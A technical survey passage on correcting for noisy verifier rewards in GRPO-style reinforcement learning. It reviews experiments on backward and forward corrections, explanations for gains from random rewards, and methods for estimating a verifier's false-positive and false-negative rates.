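El Mansouri and colleagues ran the largest published set of comparisons between corrected and uncorrected training. Their main experiments used Dr. GRPO on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, with five responses per prompt, a KL weight of 0.01 and no clipping of the probability ratio. Training lasted ten epochs, or roughly 1,170 steps of 64 prompts each. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems. All runs used the same random seed.

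In Dr. GRPO, the backward correction only multiplies each advantage by $1/J$. The table lists this multiplier alongside the final accuracy for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

| $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | Multiplier | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 74.33 | – | 65.69 | – |
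| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

They repeated the comparison with three larger models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, at two noise levels each. The correction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 39.49% to 45.16% when the two error rates were 0.1 and 0.2, and from 24.87% to 31.58% when they were 0.3 and 0.4. With clean rewards it reached 52.24%. Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.6 points at the lower noise level and 4.9 at the higher. Llama-3.2-3B gained less than a point at both levels, but its uncorrected runs were already within two points of its run with clean rewards.

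Across the two benchmarks, the corrected run scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 5.5 points on average. Each condition was run only once, so the size of any single gain is uncertain. The GRPO runs with the plain backward correction give an estimate of the variation between runs, because standardization cancels that correction and makes the corrected and uncorrected runs equivalent. The three such pairs reached 75.73 and 75.44, 76.47 and 72.82, and 72.37 and 73.13, a root-mean-square difference of about 2.2 points. Four of the 16 gains are smaller than that, and the largest is 15.5 points. Chance could easily explain individual gains of a point or two, but it is unlikely to explain higher scores in all 16 comparisons.

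With Llama-3.2-1B, the corrected runs at the three lowest noise levels ended 2.8 to 5.4 points above the run with perfect rewards. The theory does not explain this gain, because a correction can at best reproduce the clean update on average, with extra randomness added. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, helping the model generalize to new problems. But all three comparisons use the same clean run, so if that run was unlucky, it could account for the whole effect.

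For ordinary GRPO, they tested the version that divides by $\sqrt Z$, their estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. With $\rho_+=0.2$ and $\rho_-=0.1$, Qwen3-0.6B reached 77.88%, compared with 75.73% without correction and 78.38% with clean rewards. The 2.15-point gain over the uncorrected run is about as large as the variation between identical runs.

Cai and colleagues also injected errors at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. They trained models including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and evaluated them on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing 16 answers per problem. They report that both corrections outperformed uncorrected training and came close to training without injected errors, and that the forward correction converged fastest and most stably.

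They state that they averaged over five random seeds. If each seed were a separate training run, their evidence would be stronger than that of El Mansouri and colleagues, but the seeds may have varied only the sampling of answers at evaluation. In one of their tables, for example, the spread for a model on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, is 0.0 points, and five independent training runs would hardly ever agree so closely.

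### Corrected runs with real verifiers

Both groups also trained with verifiers that make their own mistakes, using estimates of their error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues used two learned reward models as verifiers, counting a positive score as acceptance and a negative score as rejection. They estimated the error rates on held-out solutions, half of them altered to be wrong. The table gives the results on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO.

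| Reward model | $\hat\rho_+$ | $\hat\rho_-$ | $\hat J$ | Trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.52 | 59.21 |

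The correction helped in every case, but the uncorrected results do not fit the estimated rates. AceMath-7B-RM has the higher $J$, so it should have produced more accurate models. Without the correction, however, both models ended up less accurate with it than with the other reward model, and Llama-3.2-1B was more than 11 points worse. Qwen3-0.6B trained with ordinary GRPO was also less accurate with AceMath-7B-RM (72.37%) than with the other reward model (76.47%). Either the reward models' error rates on altered reference solutions differ from their rates on the policy's own answers, or their errors depend on the content of the response. In both cases, the two rates used for the correction do not describe the verdicts that the policy received.

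Qwen3-0.6B gained 2.65 points with ordinary GRPO and 2.81 with $\sqrt Z$. On APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, El Mansouri and colleagues used a reward model with estimated error rates of 0.53 and 0.233. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 9.01% to 10.50% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.55% to 8.68%. Llama's gain amounts to about five of the 3,765 problems.

Cai and colleagues compared four ways of using verifiers on the same six benchmarks. The first used a rule-based checker, and the second used a language-model judge. The third, called appeals, sent some of the rule's rejections to a small language model and accepted the answers for which the model overturned the rejection. The fourth used the appeals to estimate the false-negative rate and applied the forward correction. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks.

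| Model | Untrained | Rule | Judge | Appeals | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Cai and colleagues emphasize that the corrected method beat appeals alone in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The plain rule is a stronger baseline, since it did better than appeals alone for three of the four models. The forward correction improved on the rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average.

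Those gains combine the effects of several changes. The rule-based runs used ordinary GRPO, while the corrected runs skipped its centring and standardization and learned from groups with unanimous verdicts. The same changes would have occurred with any constant in place of $1-\hat\rho_-$, so the table does not show how much the estimated error rate contributed.

### Why a change of scale might help

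The results of El Mansouri and colleagues' Dr. GRPO runs are even harder to explain, because the corrected and uncorrected runs differ only in the multiplier $1/J$. A larger reward could help in several ways.

**The KL penalty.** At $J=0.1$, the correction lowers the effective penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.001, which could matter in a network that uses the same parameters for all prompts. This explanation fits Qwen3-0.6B, whose gains rise steadily from 0.7 to 8.0 points as the multiplier grows. It does not fit Llama-3.2-1B, which gained 10.4 points at the lowest noise level, where the weight fell only from 0.01 to 0.008, and 3.6 points at the highest.

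AdamW cancels a constant multiplier almost entirely, so a larger reward did not simply mean longer steps. The runs also limited the gradient norm to 1. If the multiplier pushed more gradients over that limit, the limit would have reduced the influence of unusually large ones. El Mansouri and colleagues do not report how often gradients exceeded it.

The main runs left out GRPO's usual ratio clipping. El Mansouri and colleagues tested its effect in 50-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B. The columns give GSM8K accuracy without clipping and with PPO-style clipping.

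| $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | No clipping, uncorrected | No clipping, corrected | PPO clipping, uncorrected | PPO clipping, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 51.30 | 58.01 | 56.95 | 60.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 47.04 | 52.78 | 53.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 41.77 | 47.40 | 48.52 | 56.18 |

Ordinary clipping helped about as much as the correction did, and using both helped most. The correction still raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.7 points under PPO clipping, so the lack of clipping in the main experiments cannot fully explain its benefit. The lack of clipping may have lowered accuracy in those experiments, though. At error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the model reached 56.18% after 50 steps with clipping and correction, compared with 54.66% after ten epochs with correction alone. With very tight clipping limits, the correction raised accuracy by about a point or less, and at the highest noise level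 it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean with or without the backward correction, so the baseline cannot explain the backward correction's gains. It may well explain the gains from the forward correction, which replaces the group mean with a constant.

Chance variation between runs could explain the smaller gains and why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B runs beat the clean one, but not why all 16 comparisons came out the same way.

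None of these explanations accounts for all of the results. The consistent direction of the results suggests that increasing the reward's scale helps in this training setup. The experiments do not test whether $1/J$ is the right increase.

### What happens when the rates are wrong

If the corrections helped because they used the right error rates, they should help less with the wrong ones. Cai and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by injecting errors at true rates of 0.1 and 0.2 but giving the algorithms false-positive rates between 0 and 0.2 and false-negative rates between 0.1 and 0.3.

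The forward correction performed about equally well across the range of estimated rates. Cai and colleagues present this as robustness, but one would also expect it if the estimated rate is merely a baseline, since varying it over this range moves the subtracted constant only from 0.9 to 0.7 and never changes the expected update. A more demanding test would include estimated false-negative rates of 0, where accepted responses get a weight of 0 and the policy learns only from rejections, and 1, where the weights are the raw verdicts.

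The backward correction worked well when the error-rate estimates were too low and worse when they were too high. In the centred version that Cai and colleagues describe, the two rates affect the coefficient only through their sum, so the test amounts to changing the multiplier from 1.25 to 1.67 when the right value is 1.43. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the larger variance from dividing by a smaller number. But a larger multiplier scales the expected update by the same factor as the noise, so the loss must have come from the size of the update or from chance.

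This result and that of El Mansouri and colleagues could both be true, although they appear to conflict. In one training setup, increasing the multiplier beyond the theoretical value reduced accuracy, and in the other, increasing it from 1 to that value raised accuracy by up to 15 points. Both would be true if accuracy peaked near $1/J$, as the theory of the correction would suggest, or if each setup had its own best reward scale, unrelated to the verifier.

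A sweep over multipliers would distinguish between these possibilities. The experimenter would run uncorrected Dr. GRPO with every advantage multiplied by 1, 1.4, 3.3 or 10, at several noise levels and with clean rewards, using the same clipping and several seeds. At each noise level, one of these runs would be identical to the corrected run. If the best multiplier rose with the noise and stayed close to $1/J$, the error rates would be useful for choosing it. If the same multiplier were best at every noise level, including zero noise, the correction would have worked only by fixing a poorly tuned reward scale.

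El Mansouri and colleagues report 10 to 20 hours per run on a single A100 processor. At that rate, testing the four multipliers with clean rewards and at two noise levels, with five seeds each, would take 600 to 1,200 processor-hours. The equivalent control for the forward correction would use the weight $\tilde r-b$ with several fixed values of $b$, chosen without any estimate of the false-negative rate.

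### Gains from verdicts that carry no information

Some models can become more accurate without learning from the verdicts, although all of these experiments assume otherwise. A program that accepts every response with the same fixed probability has $J=0$, so the expected update is zero. Yet Promptfoo's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Makes Models Faster, Not Smarter* cites research from June 2025 in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true ones.

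According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with rewards unrelated to correctness made the model reason by writing code in over 90% of its answers, up from about 65%. The article attributes the learning to the probability ratio (a token's new probability divided by its old one), since the advantages are noise.

Clipping could cause this. The proof that the expected update is zero covers an unclipped update at the policy that produced the responses. If training takes several steps on the same responses with ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with probability 0.9 can reach a ratio of at most 1.11. Clipping therefore never stops updates that make the token more likely, but it does stop updates that make it less likely once its probability falls below 0.72. The random updates no longer cancel, and on balance they favour what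 the model already tends to write. If a model's most common way of reasoning is also its most accurate, its accuracy will rise.

Another explanation is contamination. Qwen2.5's training data included large amounts of web text, which may contain benchmark problems and their official solutions. Training on arbitrary rewards could then lead the model to recall memorized answers. Researchers can test for contamination by showing the model only the first part of a benchmark problem and checking whether it can complete the problem and give the answer.

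Llama models did not show the same gains. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes differences between Llama and Qwen under weak or noisy rewards to their earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math had seen an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text, and Llama began to behave like Qwen after further training on mathematics. This supports the view that random rewards bring out skills a model already has. It does not rule out contamination, because a trillion tokens of mathematics could well include benchmark problems. Testing on problems written after the training data was collected would help separate these explanations, since a good reasoning habit would still work on them but memorization would not.

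Cai and colleagues' results with the language-model judge fit this pattern. The judge's verdicts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 carried almost no information. Training with a judge still raised that model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.0% to 62.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.4%. Three of the four models they trained are Qwen models or derived from them, so those models' gains over their untrained versions are weak evidence about the quality of the verdicts.

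The comparison between corrected and uncorrected runs is less exposed to this problem because both start from the same model, but a change in the baseline or scale could also change how strongly training amplifies the model's existing habits. AIME 2025 is a partial check because the contest took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. On its 30 problems, the forward correction beat the plain rule by 5.1 points (about one and a half problems) for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1.1 points (about a third of a problem) for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

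A control with random verdicts and otherwise identical settings shows how much a model gains without any information from the verifier. Rad and colleagues included one, the run with both rates at 0.5. It gained 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for the clean run, so most of the clean run's gain probably came from the verdicts. Neither Cai and colleagues nor El Mansouri and colleagues report such a run in their main comparisons.

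## Finding out the error rates

In an experiment with injected errors, the experimenter chooses the two error rates and so knows them. With a real verifier, the training log contains only acceptances and rejections, so estimating the rates requires another source of information. Each such source relies on an assumption that may be false.

### What the verdicts leave open

Suppose the error rates are constant and a verifier accepts 45% of a policy's responses. The acceptance rate is $q=\rho_++J\,a$, where $a$ is the policy's accuracy, so the one observed number depends on three unknowns. The table gives four explanations of the 45% rate and what each implies if the rate later rises to 66%.

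| $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | $J$ | Accuracy when 45% are accepted | Accuracy when 66% are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

All four rows fit the log perfectly. Under the first three the policy improved by 21 to 35 points, and under the last it got 30 points worse. The last row comes from the second by replacing $a$ with $1-a$, $\rho_+$ with $1-\rho_-$ and $\rho_-$ with $1-\rho_+$, which keeps the acceptance rate the same but changes the sign of $J$. So we cannot even tell from the verdicts whether training is helping.

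More verdicts only give a more precise estimate of $q$. Looking at all the responses to a prompt together does not help either, because with independent errors the number of acceptances among them follows a binomial distribution that depends on $q$ alone.

A designer who assumes that $J$ is positive can get upper limits on both error rates from the log. The acceptance rate then always lies between $\rho_+$ and $1-\rho_-$, so $\rho_+$ is at most the lowest acceptance rate observed and $\rho_-$ is at most 1 minus the highest. If the acceptance rate climbs from 45% to 66% during a run, then $\rho_+\le0.45$ and $\rho_-\le0.34$, which still allows any $J$ from 0.21 to 1.

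### Labelling a calibration set

The most direct way to estimate the error rates is to run the verifier on responses already known to be correct or incorrect. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, take correct answers to them, and corrupt half of these answers by changing numbers in mathematics and adding bugs to code. The share of corrupted answers that the verifier accepts estimates $\rho_+$, and the share of intact answers that it rejects estimates $\rho_-$. The even split doesn't bias the estimates, because each rate is calculated from the corrupted or the intact answers alone.

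Their Proposition 5.6 gives a sufficient number of examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent values strays from its expected value, says that an estimated rate based on $m$ examples misses by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. If both rates miss by less than $t$, their sum misses by less than $2t$, and so does $J$. Setting $2t=\delta J$ and allowing a total failure probability $\eta$ gives

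$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\delta^2J^2}\log\frac4\eta$$

examples in each class for a relative error of at most $\delta$ in $J$. On GSM8K, the 20% split provides 747 examples per class. At 95% confidence the error in $J$ is then at most 0.108, which is 23.5% of the estimated $J$ for the reward model Llama3.1-8B-ORM and 18.4% for AceMath-7B-RM.

The bound is conservative because it covers the worst case. The ordinary formula for the standard error of a proportion gives 95% margins of about 0.045 and 0.036, or 10% and 6% of $J$. With either method, the number of examples needed for a given relative error grows as $1/J^2$. For a verifier with error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, estimating $J$ to within 20% takes about 4,700 examples per class under the ordinary formula and about 22,000 under the bound.

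Sampling error is a smaller concern, however, than the difference between spoiled reference answers and the policy's own mistakes. A spoiled answer keeps the layout, vocabulary and most of the reasoning of a good solution, so a reward model might accept it more readily than a real mistake. It might also reject it more readily, because the changed number contradicts the next line. If AceMath-7B-RM accepted 20% of the policy's own mistakes, rather than the 2% it accepted among the spoiled answers, $J$ would be 0.41 instead of 0.59, and the backward correction would make updates about 30% too small. The intact answers may also be unrepresentative, since a policy's correct solutions need not look like the dataset's. The training results with the two reward models did not follow their estimated $J$, so a mismatch of this sort is plausible.

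Labelling the policy's own responses avoids the mismatch but requires more labelling. If the policy is right 5% of the time, someone has to label about 15,000 responses to find 747 correct ones. The verifier's errors also tend to cluster by prompt. One study measured an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for a rule-based checker. At that correlation, eight responses to one prompt provide as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones, so it is better to label one response from each of many prompts.

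Labels can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's wrong answers to build faulty labels, but 16.4% of these supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the equivalence check failed. If a calibration set had the same defect, a verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 would appear to accept $0.836\times0.1+0.164\times0.8=21\%$ of wrong answers, about twice the true rate. The better the verifier is at recognizing correct answers, the more the bad labels inflate its apparent false-positive rate.

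Gupta and Joshi recommend that papers publish the two error rates, or $J$ and its margin of error, measured on responses that the policy itself wrote, once when training begins and again when it finishes. Papers need to measure twice because the rates can drift as the policy changes.

### Rechecking the rejections

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so most of the uncertainty is about their false-negative rate. One way to estimate it with less work than labelling is to send some of the rejected answers to a second verifier. *TinyV* (2025) introduced a small language model for this, and Cai and colleagues use it to estimate $\rho_-$ during training.

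A figure from the same work shows why the estimate needs care. According to Gupta and Joshi, an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected found that 38.5% were correct. Cai and colleagues quote this in their opening figure as a rate of false negatives, but it is the share of rejections that were mistakes. To convert it into $\rho_-$, one needs to know how often the checker accepts. If the checker makes no false positives and $f$ is the share of its rejections that were mistakes, then

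$$\rho_-=\frac{f\,(1-q)}{f\,(1-q)+q}.$$

The numerator counts the correct responses that the checker rejected and the denominator counts all correct responses. With $f=0.385$ the answer depends heavily on $q$:

| Accepted, of 1,000 responses | Rejected though correct | All correct responses | $\rho_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 308 | 508 | 61% |
| 500 | 193 | 693 | 28% |
| 800 | 77 | 877 | 9% |

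The estimator of Cai and colleagues applies this conversion at every training step:

1. Send each rejected response to TinyV with probability 0.1.
2. Count the rejections that TinyV overturns and divide by 0.1. This estimates $F$, the number of correct responses among all the rejections.
3. Divide $F$ by $F+A$, where $A$ is the number of responses that the rule accepted.
4. Average the result with earlier steps, giving the newest one a weight of 0.1.

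They also add tiny constants to the fraction to avoid dividing by zero. Step 3 follows their appendices because the formula in their main text appears to contain a misprint. Its denominator includes only the overturned rejections, so it would give a rate of about 10 regardless of the data.

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the verifier accepts 380 and rejects 620, 80 of them wrongly. About 62 rejections go to appeal, and a perfect second verifier would overturn about 8. Scaling up to all 620 rejections gives $F=80$ and an estimate of $80/460=17\%$. This is a little below the true 20% because the method counts the 60 wrong acceptances as correct responses. With only about eight overturned rejections, a single step's estimate has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Averaging across steps reduces this to about 1 point if the rate stays constant.

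A larger error can come from the second verifier. Suppose the policy is right 10% of the time, the rule never accepts a wrong answer, and its false-negative rate is 20%. Out of 1,000 responses, the rule accepts 80 and rejects 920, of which 20 are correct. If TinyV accepts all 20 but also accepts 5% of the 900 wrong ones, $F$ is 65 and the estimated rate is $65/145=45\%$. A small false-positive rate in the second verifier more than doubles the estimate because a weak policy produces so many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

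Cai and colleagues' published appeal counts suggest that this matters in practice. In their corrected run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 9.3% of all responses went to appeal, and TinyV overturned 27% of the rejections it examined. If the run used the default sampling probability of 0.1, the rule must have rejected about 93% of all responses. These averages imply a false-negative rate of roughly 78%, far above the 7% to 14% usual for rule-based checkers in mathematics. Either the rule really was rejecting that many correct answers, perhaps because the model put them in the wrong format, or TinyV was wrongly overturning many rejections. Hand-labelling a few hundred appeals would show which.

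An inflated estimate may not have hurt the run. The forward correction uses $1-\hat\rho_-$ only as a baseline, and a baseline works best when it is close to the average verdict. If the rule accepted about 7% of responses, subtracting 0.22 would give much less noisy updates than subtracting 0.9.

A trusted second verifier can also recheck a sample of the 380 accepted responses. Scaling up from the sample gives about 60 wrong responses among the 380. The false-positive rate is then 60 out of 600 wrong responses, or 10%, and the false-negative rate is 80 out of 400 correct ones, or 20%. If the second verifier makes mistakes too, the recheck measures only how often the two verifiers disagree.

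### Several verifiers and no labels

Statisticians faced this problem earlier in medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often clinicians err when several of them assess the same patients and nobody knows the patients' true condition. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the error rates of two tests, also without knowing the true condition, by applying both tests to two groups of patients.

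Both methods assume that verifiers' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that among correct responses, and separately among incorrect ones, whether one verifier errs is independent of whether another does. The first step in checking whether the error rates can be identified is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent observed proportions. Each verifier has two unknown error rates, and each population of responses has one unknown accuracy. With $k$ verifiers there are $2^k$ possible patterns of verdicts, whose proportions sum to 1, so each population gives $2^k-1$ independent proportions.

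| Verifiers | Populations | Unknowns | Observed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

A single verifier always gives fewer numbers than there are unknowns, however many populations it marks, because each new population adds one of each. In the last two rows, there are as many numbers as unknowns.

For three verifiers the solution can be written out. Let $C_{ij}$ be the covariance between the verdicts of verifiers $i$ and $j$. Under conditional independence the two verdicts vary together only because both respond to correctness, so

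$$C_{ij}=J_iJ_j\,a(1-a).$$

The average product of all three deviations from the mean, $T$, is $J_1J_2J_3\,a(1-a)(1-2a)$. If all three values of $J$ are positive, they cancel in the ratio

$$z=\frac{T}{\sqrt{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}}}=\frac{1-2a}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac12\left(1-\frac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+4}}\right).$$

With the accuracy known, $J_1^2=C_{12}C_{13}/\big(C_{23}\,a(1-a)\big)$, and $\rho_+=q-Ja$ for each verifier. Suppose $C_{12}=0.1176$, $C_{13}=C_{23}=0.084$ and $T=0.01176$. Then $z=0.408$, which gives an accuracy of 0.4 and $J$ values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 without any labelled responses. The mirror-image solution, with every $J$ negative and an accuracy of 0.6, also fits, so the designer has to know that the verifiers are better than chance to choose between the two.

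Hui and Walter's design uses a second population instead of a third verifier. A verifier's acceptance rates on the two populations differ by $J$ times the difference in the populations' accuracy, so dividing this difference for one verifier by the difference for another gives the ratio of their values of $J$. The covariance between the two verifiers' verdicts within each population then determines the remaining unknowns. If the populations have the same accuracy, the second one adds no information.

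The verifier must also have the same error rates on both populations, which is hard to arrange. Answers to easy and hard prompts differ in accuracy, but verifiers often err more on the hard ones. Answers from two models also differ in accuracy, but Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rate of correctly rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger.

### When verifiers share their mistakes

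Conditional independence fails whenever verifiers are wrong about the same responses. The method treats all agreement as evidence of accuracy, so shared errors make the verifiers look more accurate than they are. In the extreme case, the three verifiers are copies of one checker with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, and the policy is right half the time. The copies always agree, so the method estimates that they never err and that the policy's accuracy is 0.45, as in the first row of the table that opened this section.

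If verifiers share some of their errors, the estimates are biased in proportion to the sharing. Suppose three verifiers each have a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 on the same policy. On 40% of responses a common cause gives all three the same verdict, and on the rest they err independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.41, and the formulas above give a false-positive rate of 0.06, a false-negative rate of 0.10 and a $J$ of 0.83 instead of 0.7. The data can't reveal this bias, because all seven observed numbers are needed to estimate the seven unknowns. A fourth verifier would give 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, leaving enough to test the assumption of independent errors.

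A correlation near 0.4 is about what researchers find among language-model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18,$$

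where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, or 5.1%, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges shared a bias: just over half of these unanimous mistakes involved choosing the label "contradiction" too readily. Gupta and Joshi report that smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve.

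Using judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses. Frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges from the Gemini family. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones did help. On RewardBench the effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83, and on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, they rose from 1.96 to 3.11. The frontier judges were more accurate on RewardBench, so the added judges made the panel more independent but lowered the judges' average accuracy there.

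These judges chose between labels or between responses and did not mark answers as right or wrong, so the exact figures may not carry over to verifiers in RLVR, but the same concern applies. A string-matching rule, a symbolic checker and a language-model judge probably make different formatting errors. But if all three compare the response with the same answer key, a mistake in the key causes errors in all three, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal it.

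### Asking the same verifier twice

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the noise table to reinforcement learning, estimated its entries without labels. They observed the reward for the same state and action repeatedly, took the most common value as the true reward, and counted how often individual observations differed from it. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the majority of five verdicts is wrong for 0.9% of incorrect responses and 5.8% of correct ones. More repetitions reduce both percentages.

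This works only if the verifier draws fresh randomness each time. A deterministic checker gives the same verdict every time, so the votes are always unanimous and the estimated error rates are zero, as with the three copies of one checker.

A language-model judge with random sampling can give different verdicts on the same response, but this variation measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy. If the judge accepts a wrong proof 90% of the time, the majority vote declares the proof correct, and the method counts the judge's correct rejections as errors. Averaging removes the random part of a judge's errors but not the part that depends on the response.

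### Responses whose correctness is known in advance

Research on classifiers with noisy labels offers another way to estimate the error rates without true labels. Under constant rates, the chance that an example has a noisy label of 1 is $\rho_+$ plus $J$ times the chance that its true label is 1. This probability is lowest, at $\rho_+$, for examples that are certainly 0, and highest, at $1-\rho_-$, for examples that are certainly 1. If the data contain both kinds of example, called anchor points, one can train a model to predict the noisy label from an example's features and read both rates from its lowest and highest predictions.

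*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Scott, Blanchard and Handy, 2013) states the condition for estimating the error rates from noisy labels, which is that neither class's distribution may be a mixture that includes the other's. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) describes how to estimate the rates from the lowest and highest predicted probabilities that a noisy label is positive.

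Prompts can serve as anchor points for estimating the error rates. If the policy never solves a prompt, every acceptance is a false positive, and if it always solves a prompt, every rejection is a false negative. So the designer looks for the lowest acceptance rate across prompts to estimate the false-positive rate, and the highest to estimate the false-negative rate.

Estimating the error rates from the lowest and highest acceptance rates across prompts can fail in two ways. First, the groups may be too small. With eight responses per prompt, a verifier with $\rho_+=0.1$ accepts none of them on 43% of the unsolvable prompts, so the lowest observed rate is 0 and the naive estimate of $\rho_+$ is 0 instead of 0.1. Estimating the extremes accurately requires more responses per prompt or a statistical model of the sampling. Second, there may be no anchors, meaning prompts that the policy always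 fails or always solves. If the policy's accuracy ranges only from 10% to 90% across prompts, then with true rates of $\rho_+=0.1$ and $\rho_-=0.2$ the acceptance rate ranges from 0.17 to 0.73. The designer would then estimate error rates of 0.17 and 0.27, and a $J$ of 0.56 instead of 0.7. Missing anchors always bias both error rate estimates upward.

Anchors can also be constructed. A blank response is certainly wrong, an answer checked against the key to a different problem is nearly always wrong, and the reference answer is certainly right if the key is correct. Running the verifier on these responses measures its error rates on them, but those rates equal the rates on the policy's own responses only if the constant-rates assumption holds. Real verifiers violate this assumption. For example, a checker that rejects every blank may still accept a tenth of plausible wrong answers.

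### Learning without the rates

The last approach doesn't require estimating the error rates. Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, trained classifiers on noisy labels using the difference between two losses. The first compares the prediction for an example with that example's noisy label, and the second compares a prediction with a label drawn at random from another example. A classifier that always predicts the more common label gains nothing, because it does equally well on both comparisons.

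For yes-or-no predictions $f$ and noisy labels $\tilde y$, the chance that the two agree, minus the chance that $f$ agrees with an unrelated label, works out as

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\tilde y)=2J\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,y),$$

where $y$ is the true label. The noise multiplies every classifier's score by the same $J$, so the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones if $J$ is positive. Covariance is not quite accuracy, though. The two rank classifiers alike when the true classes are equally common, and otherwise the peer term needs a weight to make them match, which brings back a quantity somebody has to know or tune.

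Reinforcement learning already uses the idea behind peer loss. The verdict on another response to the same prompt can serve as a baseline, and GRPO's group mean is the average of several such baselines. A designer who wants peer loss for verifiers can therefore leave centred training unchanged.

### What each use needs

The effort worth spending on estimating the error rates depends on how the designer will use the estimate. Unless stated otherwise, the entries in the table are for constant error rates and one verdict per response.

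| Use | Needed |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected training that improves accuracy | The sign of $J$ |
| Forward correction | The formula asks for $\rho_-$, but any constant gives the right direction |
| Sum of corrected verdicts on the steps of a solution | $\rho_+$ for the direction |
| Backward correction with mean-centred rewards | $J$, the sum of the two rates |
| Matching the KL penalty to that of a perfect verifier | $J$ |
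| Dividing by $\sqrt Z$ in GRPO | Both rates |
| Converting an acceptance rate into an accuracy | Both rates |
| Prompts with different error rates | $J$ for each kind of prompt |

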